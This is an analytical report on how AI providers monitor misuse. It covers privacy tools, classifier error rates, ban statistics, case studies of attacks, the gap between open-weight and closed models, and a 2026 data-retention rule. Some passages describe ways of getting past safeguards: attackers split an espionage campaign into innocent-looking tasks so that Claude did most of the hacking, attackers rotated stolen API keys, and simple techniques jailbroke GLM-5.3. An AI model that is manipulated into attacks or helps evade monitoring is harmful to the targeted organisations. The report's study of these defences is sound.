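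Outside researchers have reached different conclusions about how well Clio protects privacy. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested a local copy of Clio and extracted private details from up to 65 percent of invented medical chats. Anthropic has since let three research groups study Claude users through the tool, without access to the conversations. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the shared data and could not identify any users, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026). Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

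These privacy results don't apply when Anthropic uses Clio to catch misusers. For that purpose, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final check for private information, and it can link the results to individual accounts, which it must do to ban anyone. Only a few authorised staff can see these results, and Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically because of them.

In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule on its own. Staff investigated, concluded that someone was coordinating the accounts to produce spam, and removed the accounts. Clio also exposed accounts that were reselling access to Claude. It is much less useful for rare events, because a single request for help with a terrible crime does not form a cluster. It also leaves out some accounts,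 including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention.

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for mistakes in its classifiers. A separate model rated how concerning a random sample of conversations were, and Tamkin and colleagues compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement). But the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV, apparently because CVs contain so much personal information. They also flagged ordinary programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, though, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats the separate model's ratings as correct, but that model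 presumably makes mistakes too.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if misuse is rare enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that customers have ten million conversations with a model and one in 10,000 is serious misuse. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the 1,000 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the innocent ones will flag 900 harmful conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. Only about 8 percent of the flags are right, and a provider that banned every flagged user would ban about 11 innocent people for each guilty one.

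The problem gets worse as the misuse gets rarer. If only ten of the 10 million conversations involved a biological weapon, the same classifier would flag nine of them, along with the same 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one in 1,000 flagged conversations would involve a biological weapon.

A provider could make the classifier stricter about what it flags. If that cut the false positive rate to 0.01 percent but also cut the share of misuse caught to 60 percent, the classifier would produce 600 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Far fewer innocent users would be flagged, but the classifier would miss 400 harmful conversations instead of 100.

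The alternative is to keep the sensitive classifier and check its flags. Suppose a model reviews the recent activity of each flagged account, keeping 90 percent of the correct flags and dismissing 95 percent of the false ones. A person then reads the conversations that are still flagged and confirms 95 percent of the harmful ones and 2 percent of the innocent ones.

| | Harmful conversations | Innocent conversations | Share that are harmful |
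|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the classifier | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| After the account review | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| After a person has read them | 770 | 10 | 99% |

The provider could now ban users with reasonable confidence, although it would have missed 230 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. Each extra check protects innocent users from punishment but also clears some guilty ones.

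The account review also reduces the number of innocent conversations that staff read from about 10,000 to 500. But reviewers often need context, and if they open ten more conversations from each account, they will read 5,500 innocent conversations. The review also exposes more text to software, because the model has to look through the recent activity of about 10,000 innocent users, and the provider has to have stored that activity.

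This example probably overstates how well the account review works, because it assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If the classifier flags a CV because it is full of names and addresses, another model might well flag it for the same reason. If the account review dismissed only 70 percent of the false flags, staff would have to read 3,000 innocent conversations, and only 21 percent of the conversations they read would be harmful.

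Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which covers business customers of its most capable models, allows only a small set of approved reviewers to read these conversations. Their software prevents them from copying or downloading anything, and it records each access in a log that they cannot alter. These rules make it harder for a reviewer to leak or browse private conversations, but they don't change how many innocent conversations the reviewer has to read, which depends on error rates that providers rarely publish.

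### Bans and appeals

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The earlier figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and a later update covering the second half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
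|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, and Anthropic does not explain why. Misuse may have increased, or detection may have improved. Suppose a provider bans 500 of the 1,000 accounts misusing its service, then bans 900 in the next period. The number of misusing accounts may have grown to 1,800 with half still caught, or stayed at 1,000 with 90 percent caught. A rule change or a wave of automated sign-ups could also raise the total without much change in serious misuse.

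Most of the 11.4 million were probably not dangerous. Anthropic also bans people for opening an account from a country it does not serve or for breaking its terms of service, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. For a study of cyberattacks, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In six of those months, it banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons. Even if the study left out many cyber cases, accounts banned for cyber misuse must have been a tiny fraction of the total.

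Successful appeals rose much faster than bans, from 1,700 to 42,000. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to give people a second chance. It is hard to say how many innocent people lost their accounts. If everyone who was banned had been as likely to be innocent as those who appealed, about 1.2 million innocent people would have lost theirs. That is almost certainly too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal and someone running thousands of spam accounts is unlikely to bother. But 42,000 is probably too low, because some innocent people will have given up and opened an account with another company.

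OpenAI and Google publish less about bans. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no total for banned accounts. In its threat reports, the company counts networks instead, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 since February 2024. A network might be five accounts or 500, so this figure can't be compared with Anthropic's totals. OpenAI also has to report its enforcement actions in the European Union, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and that one piece of content can lead to several actions. The figures therefore don't show how many users OpenAI suspended. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes disabling the accounts of people who misuse Gemini, but its summary doesn't give a number.

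### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material is the only type of misuse that AI companies disclose reporting to an outside body in large numbers. American companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079.

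About 84 percent of Anthropic's reports came from hash-matching, and another 2,018 came from a classifier for illegal images that nobody has catalogued. Hash-matching produces few false flags, because an innocent photograph is very unlikely to match a known illegal one. It also doesn't require anyone to judge what a user meant. Fraud and cyberattacks rarely leave such clear evidence, so the success of hash-matching is weak evidence of how well providers detect them.

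OpenAI's child exploitation reports to NCMEC rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). Some of the increase could be because more people now use ChatGPT and upload images to it. The totals do not show how many people offended, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image and includes follow-up reports in the count. Google also publishes figures on its reports to NCMEC but, as Briefly notes, does not specify how many involve AI.

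### The espionage campaign of 2025

Some of the companies' case studies show what a ban achieves, which the totals don't. The best known is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

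Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the practical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude sometimes made the attackers' work harder by inventing findings or reporting stolen passwords that did not work.

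The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group sent several requests per second, far faster than anyone could type. This supports looking at accounts as a whole, since any single request apparently contained little to catch.

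Anthropic then investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group worked before anyone noticed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, a handful of the attempted break-ins had succeeded, and the group seems to have given other teams access to some of these networks.

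The bans took a fast and capable tool away from the attackers, at least until they could open new accounts or find another model. The bans could not remove the attackers from networks they had already entered, or recover stolen data. The warnings may have done more good, because an organisation that knows about a break-in can look for the intruders and lock them out. Anthropic could hardly have worked out whom to warn without stored records of the group's requests to Claude.

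There is little sign that the bans discouraged other attackers. About a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every type of attacker the company had investigated, from state agencies to individuals, was now using the same approach. These attackers included a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and exported whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. The case studies can't show whether there would have been even more attacks without the bans.

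### A scam network in Cambodia

Providers sometimes learn about misuse from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that probably operated from Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. OpenAI began investigating after receiving a lead from WhatsApp.

The network ran several kinds of fraud at once. Some members posed as romantic partners and then recommended fake investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others pretended to be police officers and demanded fines for invented crimes. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, create false passports and legal notices, and make images of trading platforms that did not exist.

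They also used it for office work, from which investigators learned a lot about the organisation. They translated messages between staff and kept records of employees' debts, fines and pay deductions. Some conversations mentioned people being held and trying to escape. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances, but criminal groups in the region often trap workers and force them to run scams. Some of the people whose accounts OpenAI banned may therefore have been victims themselves.

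The scammers' messages suggested that they had contacted hundreds of people, some of whom had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify the losses and does not know the total. It banned the accounts, passed information to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the network to return. A scam that mainly needs translation and friendly messages could probably continue with another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups don't always rely on a single model.

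The lead came from WhatsApp, which is a little worrying. A romance scammer's messages may look much like anyone else's, and translating a love letter isn't suspicious. WhatsApp could see the messages arriving on strangers' phones, or at least receive complaints about them. For this sort of fraud, reports from victims and other companies may be more useful than closer scanning of everyone's prompts, and would expose fewer lawful users.

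### Attacks from a stolen account

People who misuse AI may also work from an innocent customer's account. Anthropic investigated several criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. During their break-ins, the criminals stole API keys, the codes that let a business's software use an AI model at the business's expense. One of the criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

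Three weeks is a long time for these criminals, who in another attack went from one stolen code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A provider that took even a day to notice would have been too late to prevent that theft, but could still have protected the next victim.

Checking customers' identities would not have helped, because the account belonged to a real business. A sudden change in how the business used the model might have been a better clue. Anthropic compares activity with an account's usual pattern, for example to spot spikes, but this requires it to keep some record of what lawful customers normally do. Banning the account would have punished the business rather than whoever misused its key. The provider needs to cancel the stolen key and tell the owner.

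### Misuse that providers miss

Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical misuse. They also include only misuse that somebody caught. To estimate how much misuse it misses, a provider would have to search the conversations it did not flag.

This would take a lot of reading. In the invented example, the classifier missed 100 harmful conversations among the nearly ten million it left unflagged, so reviewers would have to read about a million unflagged conversations to find ten harmful ones. Almost all of that reading would intrude on people who had done nothing to attract attention. A model could do the reading instead, as in Tamkin and colleagues' comparison with Clio, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the model. In its work with outside researchers, Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories,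 and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals.

AI companies' records can omit misuse that is discovered by other means than monitoring users. In 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals were planning a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The attack code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, so the investigators were highly confident that an AI model had helped to write it, though they did not think the model was Gemini. They worked with the tool's maker to deal with the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began. They relied on studying the criminals' code rather than monitoring Google's own users. The company that made the model may have no record of the misuse, and if the criminals ran an open-weight model themselves, no provider could have one.

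## Evidence on where blocked AI users go

When a provider bans an account, it usually loses track of the person who was using it. Most of the evidence on where banned users go comes from those who were caught again, so it leaves out people who gave up and people who moved elsewhere unnoticed.

### Getting back in

A ban hardly affects some misusers because of how they operate. Some of the covert propaganda groups that Anthropic caught between December 2025 and August 2026 rotated between accounts and hid where they were connecting from. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news outlets and think tanks for a month using only API keys stolen from other customers, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist's software switched between the keys, so cancelling one would barely have slowed the attacks.

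Companies can do this on a much larger scale. The Indian news site ThePrint reported Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. By those figures, each account averaged about 43,000 exchanges, and banning one would have removed about 0.03 percent of the operation's access. Few fraudsters have Alibaba's resources, but banning a single account does little to stop anyone who can open accounts in bulk.

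The clearest case of one group using several providers is a Russian-speaking criminal operation that had previously broken into hotel booking and financial companies. It stole an AI vendor's keys to models from several providers and automatically switched to using those models for its attacks. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic believes the group wanted access to a Claude model that had not yet been released. The group tried more than a dozen ways to get it and failed each time.

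Neither the activist's case nor the hotel group's shows that a ban caused the move. A stolen key costs the thief nothing and makes the attack look like someone else's work, so it would appeal even to someone no provider had banned.

Other misusers keep using the same AI but change what they ask for. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist switched to claims from anonymous sources. That was still propaganda, but less likely to get a particular person arrested or killed.

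Safeguards may also keep attackers on weaker models. Apart from one case involving distillation, all the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 cases was on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None was on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stricter safeguards against hacking. But Anthropic also limited who could use some Mythos models, and its cases can't include misuse it failed to detect.

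### The criminal market for access

Banned users can return to the same AI model under an innocent customer's name by buying stolen access. According to Anthropic, some criminal groups do nothing but collect stolen API keys and log-ins, which they sell through brokers. Many of these go to unauthorised resellers, who use each key until it runs out and then replace it. Other buyers use the keys directly in cyberattacks.

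Resellers are not a very reliable way for blocked users to regain access. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly connected its customers to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' own Anthropic log-ins, which the group sold to other resellers. A misuser who bought from this group might have blamed Claude for the other model's results.

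This market suggests that free open-weight models are not yet good enough to replace Claude for everyone, since otherwise there would be less reason to steal access to Claude or sell a counterfeit. But Anthropic sees only the people who still want its models, not those who are happy with an open-weight model. The resellers' customers are also not all misusers. Some presumably just want a discount or live in a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

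Switching is also getting easier. Several of the groups used free, publicly available attack software that directs an AI model through each stage of a break-in. A group that loses access to one model can probably keep its software and connect it to another model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

People can escape monitoring by running open-weight models on their own hardware to misuse them, though a company that hosts these models could still monitor its customers. How much this matters depends on how capable the models are.

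*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones on an index that combines many tests of general ability. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open-weight model's files became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 4 November 2026 and matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

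A misuser who needed a model as good as Fable 5.1 and couldn't get access had to wait 64 days for one. The 93-day figure is how out of date the best open-weight model had become by early December. The 64-day wait is the better measure of how long monitoring delays a misuser.

The gap in hacking ability is longer, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April 2026 that scored 157 and 162. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so open-weight users waited four to five months for that level of ability, though the model was six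 to seven months out of date by October.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cyber tasks and several longer attacks on simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. A later AISI test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the gap has since stayed about the same.

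| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Closed model with a similar score | Wait | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | General | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | General | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
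| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking index | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 4 to 5 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Long simulated attacks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months | AISI |

Public test scores may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because developers can prepare a model for questions they have already seen. A misuser's task is more like a private test, so the wait for an open model that can do it may be longer than the table suggests.

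People who run models on home computers wait longer, because the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than those machines have. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips catch up with the best closed models within a year. An organised group can avoid this extra wait by renting servers, which a teenager with a gaming computer may not bother to do.

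Running costs would not deter a blocked user from switching models. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model completed less of the attack.

Refusals don't deter many people either. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but an outside group, the non-profit SaferAI, had similar results with the previous version. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks or its biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.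 On safety, it didn’t*.

### What a few months' delay is worth

If monitoring keeps a misuser off the best closed models, it delays their access to a given level of ability by about as long as open-weight models take to catch up. For hacking, the delay is currently four to seven months.

The gap between open-weight models and the latest models delays only misuse that needs the latest ones. A romance scammer who wants friendly messages translated could have used an open-weight model years ago, so the gap doesn't delay them. The same is true of a lot of hacking. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argues that opportunistic attackers have little need for newly discovered flaws because they still succeed with flaws that are years old.

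Where the latest models do matter, the value of a delay depends on what defenders do during it. Suppose a new model would help attackers break into 100 companies a month, and monitoring stops 80 of those break-ins. After five months, when monitoring has stopped 400 break-ins, an equally good open-weight model comes out and the attackers switch to it. If the companies are still as vulnerable, the attackers can now carry out many of those 400 break-ins, so monitoring will mostly have postponed them. If half of the companies have fixed their systems by then, about 200 of the break-ins can no longer happen.

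Anthropic tried to use such a delay in 2026. Its Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was much better than earlier models at breaking into software, so the company at first let only trusted defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later. Anthropic gave them this head start by restricting access to the model, which is a much stronger measure than monitoring everyone who uses it. The case is therefore good evidence that a head start is useful, but it shows little about how much of a head start monitoring provides.

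Finding a flaw also protects nobody until the repair reaches people's computers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security repairs that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out how to attack six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Four months is therefore plenty of time for a company that updates its software every week, but not much for a hospital that updates once a year.

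A wave of serious software flaws became public in October 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thought this was when the risks of AI hacking started to become real. But Lambert also thought it likely that more people were now working to repair software, and that the strain on emergency response teams was partly a sign that the system was working.

### Determined attackers and opportunists

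The pessimistic view is that anyone serious about misuse will go elsewhere if blocked. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer keep malicious users from getting AI with hacking abilities, and agrees. Open-weight substitutes are months behind, but they cost less, refuse little, and nobody can withdraw them. Professional attackers already use several providers and other people's accounts. On this view, monitoring mostly stops the people who would have done the least harm, while every lawful customer loses some privacy.

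The optimistic view is that many misusers aren't very committed. Sanabria's rule of thumb is that attackers don't do extra work unless something forces them to, because they want easy money. Setting up an open-weight model is extra work, and so is finding a reseller who won't steal from them. Some blocked users will look for an easier crime, and a few may stop.

Anthropic's bans offer some support for this. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers the 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse. Blockchain.News' *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* reports that Anthropic rated 33 percent of them as medium or high risk in the first half of the study and 56 percent in the second, so the low-risk share fell from about two-thirds to under half. But a low rating describes how much harm someone might do, and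 a beginner can still be very persistent. The change over the year is also ambiguous, because attackers may have become more capable, or the casual ones may have given up or gone elsewhere.

The hotel group's attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model are evidence for both views. A ban would not have stopped such a persistent group, which had already collected keys from several providers. But the group wanted a better model than the ones it had, and it never got access to that model.

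Organised criminals and state agencies will probably switch to other models when blocked, at least once open-weight models have caught up with closed ones. There is a good case that people who act on impulse will give up, but nobody has shown how many do. Monitoring should therefore help most where a few months' delay could prevent something very serious, such as an attack on a power grid. It should help least against routine fraud, although stored records can still help a provider warn the victims.

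### Sharing information about banned users

Providers could make it harder for banned users to switch to another service by telling each other whom they have banned. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) argues that a provider's own monitoring falls short because banned users can go to another model or use several at once, so developers need a central reporting system to alert one another. One precedent is American companies' legal duty to report child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. But if a law requires companies to report only what they discover, some may decide not to look.

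Bans would be a stronger deterrent if providers shared them. In the earlier example of the translator tempted by fraud, a ban cost $300 if a rival model was available and $3,000 if none was. Only the larger loss made the fraud unprofitable on average, and the translator would face that loss if every provider honoured the ban.

A translator who did nothing wrong would also lose $3,000 instead of $300. Wrongful bans are common enough for this to matter. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, and most of those users could use another company's model while they waited. If providers had shared the bans and acted on them automatically, one company's mistake would have shut those users out of all of the providers. Someone who needs AI for work could lose clients during the appeal, and might have to appeal to each company separately.

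Some of the worst mistakes would involve victims, such as the owner of a stolen key or a worker trapped in a scam compound. Professional criminals would be harder to keep out. The hotel group ran an automated system that passed identity checks and opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. A shared list of names would therefore block honest people most reliably, because they have only one name to use.

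Sharing would also do nothing about misuse of open-weight models, and might drive some misusers to them. That could make things worse, because a rival provider can still catch a fraudster who moves to its service.

It is safer to share details of the operation than of the person. Anthropic already publishes some of the internet addresses that attackers used, and other providers can search their own records for them. This is much less likely to harm an innocent customer than a blacklist is, though internet addresses can be shared or reassigned.

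There is a reasonable argument for also sharing identities in the most dangerous cases, such as weapons work. A staff member should confirm the misuse first, and the provider that receives the report should check the account rather than ban it automatically. If the original provider reverses its decision, it should tell everyone who received the report. De Mello Barreto suggests further safeguards for a legal monitoring scheme, including fixed dates for deleting data, independent oversight and a right to sue if a company shares someone's data improperly. These would also suit a shared list.

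### How to measure the share that moves

Providers could estimate how many banned users go to a competitor without showing each other their customer lists. Each would send scrambled versions of phone numbers and payment details to an independent body, which would look for matches and publish only the totals.

The totals would need a comparison group, because many people use several models anyway. For minor violations, a provider could randomly either ban a user or limit what the account can do. Suppose that within three months, 300 of 1,000 banned users and 180 of 1,000 limited users open an account with a rival. The bans would have moved about 120 people to the rival. If the rival confirmed misuse by 70 of the banned users and 20 of the limited users, the bans would have displaced misuse by about 50 people, or 5 percent of those banned.

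The true share would probably be higher, since this method misses people who use a new identity, a stolen key or a downloaded model. Police could supply some of the missing data by recording which AI models they find on computers seized in fraud and hacking cases, and whether the owner had previously been banned. This sample would include only criminals who got caught, but it is one of the few ways to see private use of open-weight models.

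Total harm also depends on how much damage a misuser can do with the substitute. A provider could give testers a sample of confirmed harmful requests from banned accounts to run on the best open-weight model in a secure setting. If that model did 80 percent of the tasks as well as the provider's model, a ban would have made little difference to a person willing to switch. Repeating the test every few months would show how quickly the benefit of a ban wears off.

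## How a 2026 data-storage rule affected Anthropic's business customers

Monitoring can drive away lawful customers as well as misusers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and began requiring 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs for its most capable models. This changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, or for most businesses. It affected only organisations with zero data retention, which had to give it up wherever they used the new models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that this overrode agreements they had negotiated.

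These organisations could still use older Claude models without storage. On Anthropic's own platform, they could also turn storage on in one workspace and leave it off in the rest. A law firm might have used Fable 5 for its marketing and an older model for its clients' cases.

Even before the 2026 rule, Anthropic kept classifier results for customers with zero data retention, and could store their text to comply with the law or combat misuse. For such customers, OpenAI keeps any image that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and may hold encrypted data from a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. But nearly all of the customers' text was not kept after the model answered, so employees couldn't read it and courts couldn't demand it. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally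 have deleted. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never had their data.

Anthropic made the rule because some attacks are visible only across many requests. It was also worried about criminals using business customers' stolen log-ins, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal activity. A business needs Anthropic's approval to get zero data retention, and few approved businesses are likely to be fronts for fraud, so misuse is more likely to come from thieves with a stolen key, rogue employees or outside users of the business's products built on Claude.

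In an August risk report, Anthropic said the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. This was only partly a prediction, because the rule had been in force for two months by then and some customers had already objected.

### Who held back

Within a day, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge. Microsoft sells Claude through its Azure cloud service but also competes with Anthropic. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes a concern that people at Anthropic might see sensitive information during an investigation if the company's systems flagged it. The ARC Prize Foundation,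 which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

By mid-September, the chipmaker Nvidia, the data company Palantir and the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton had started demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use of Anthropic's model, according to The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic’s Fable Over Data Retention* (2026) adds the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. The Information says the companies feared that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from customers' intellectual property. The rule did not allow this, and Anthropic says it has never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission. The fear persisted even though Anthropic had promised two weeks earlier to let customers hold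 the data themselves.

Even a regulated firm that trusted Anthropic completely could be unable to accept the rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 After Enterprise* reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data conflicted with privacy rules. A business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all of its customers and rewrite contracts. Some firms must also restrict who sees certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports.

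None of the six organisations named above is a bank, hospital or law firm. Most of the evidence about how the rule affected such organisations comes from general descriptions by Anthropic and the trade press. One of the clearest statements from a named bank came after Anthropic announced a new design, when Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, welcomed the change in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. In its announcement, Anthropic quotes a customer whose logs would stay under "Wells-managed keys" as saying that this was exactly what it had asked for.

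Some customers supported the original rule. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Stripe later also welcomed the chance to keep its conversation logs in its own cloud account.

### How many customers the rule cost

None of these statements gives how many customers or how much spending Anthropic lost. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says only that "many businesses declined to use Fable 5". Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about an alternative and held discussions with a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. That suggests the concern was widespread, but businesses that help redesign a product are mostly those that want to keep using it.

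Customers also had other reasons to hold back:

- **Availability.** Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June because of a US government order and restored it on 1 July, according to Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This Before Using*. Customers therefore had only three days with the model before losing it for almost three weeks.
- **Other safeguards.** Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy after a backlash.
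- **Price.** A week before the rule took effect, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted a chief executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".
- **Rival models and mistrust.** Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash as founders and researchers move* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes start-up founders moving their budgets to much cheaper open-weight models. Some also feared that Anthropic would start competing with them.

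Anthropic could probably separate the rule's effect from these other causes. The rule changed nothing for businesses that had never had zero data retention, so they could serve as a comparison group, as untracked drivers did in Jin and Vasserman's study. Suppose that in August these businesses spend 60 percent of their Claude budgets on Fable, while customers with zero data retention spend 25 percent. Anthropic then lets the second group use Fable without having their data stored. By November, the second group's share has risen to 50 percent and the comparison group's to 65 percent. The second group's share has risen by 20 points more, which is a reasonable estimate of how much the rule had reduced it. The remaining 15-point gap would have other causes, such as banks taking longer to approve new software. Anthropic would have to count separately the customers who had stopped using Claude.

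### How the providers changed their designs

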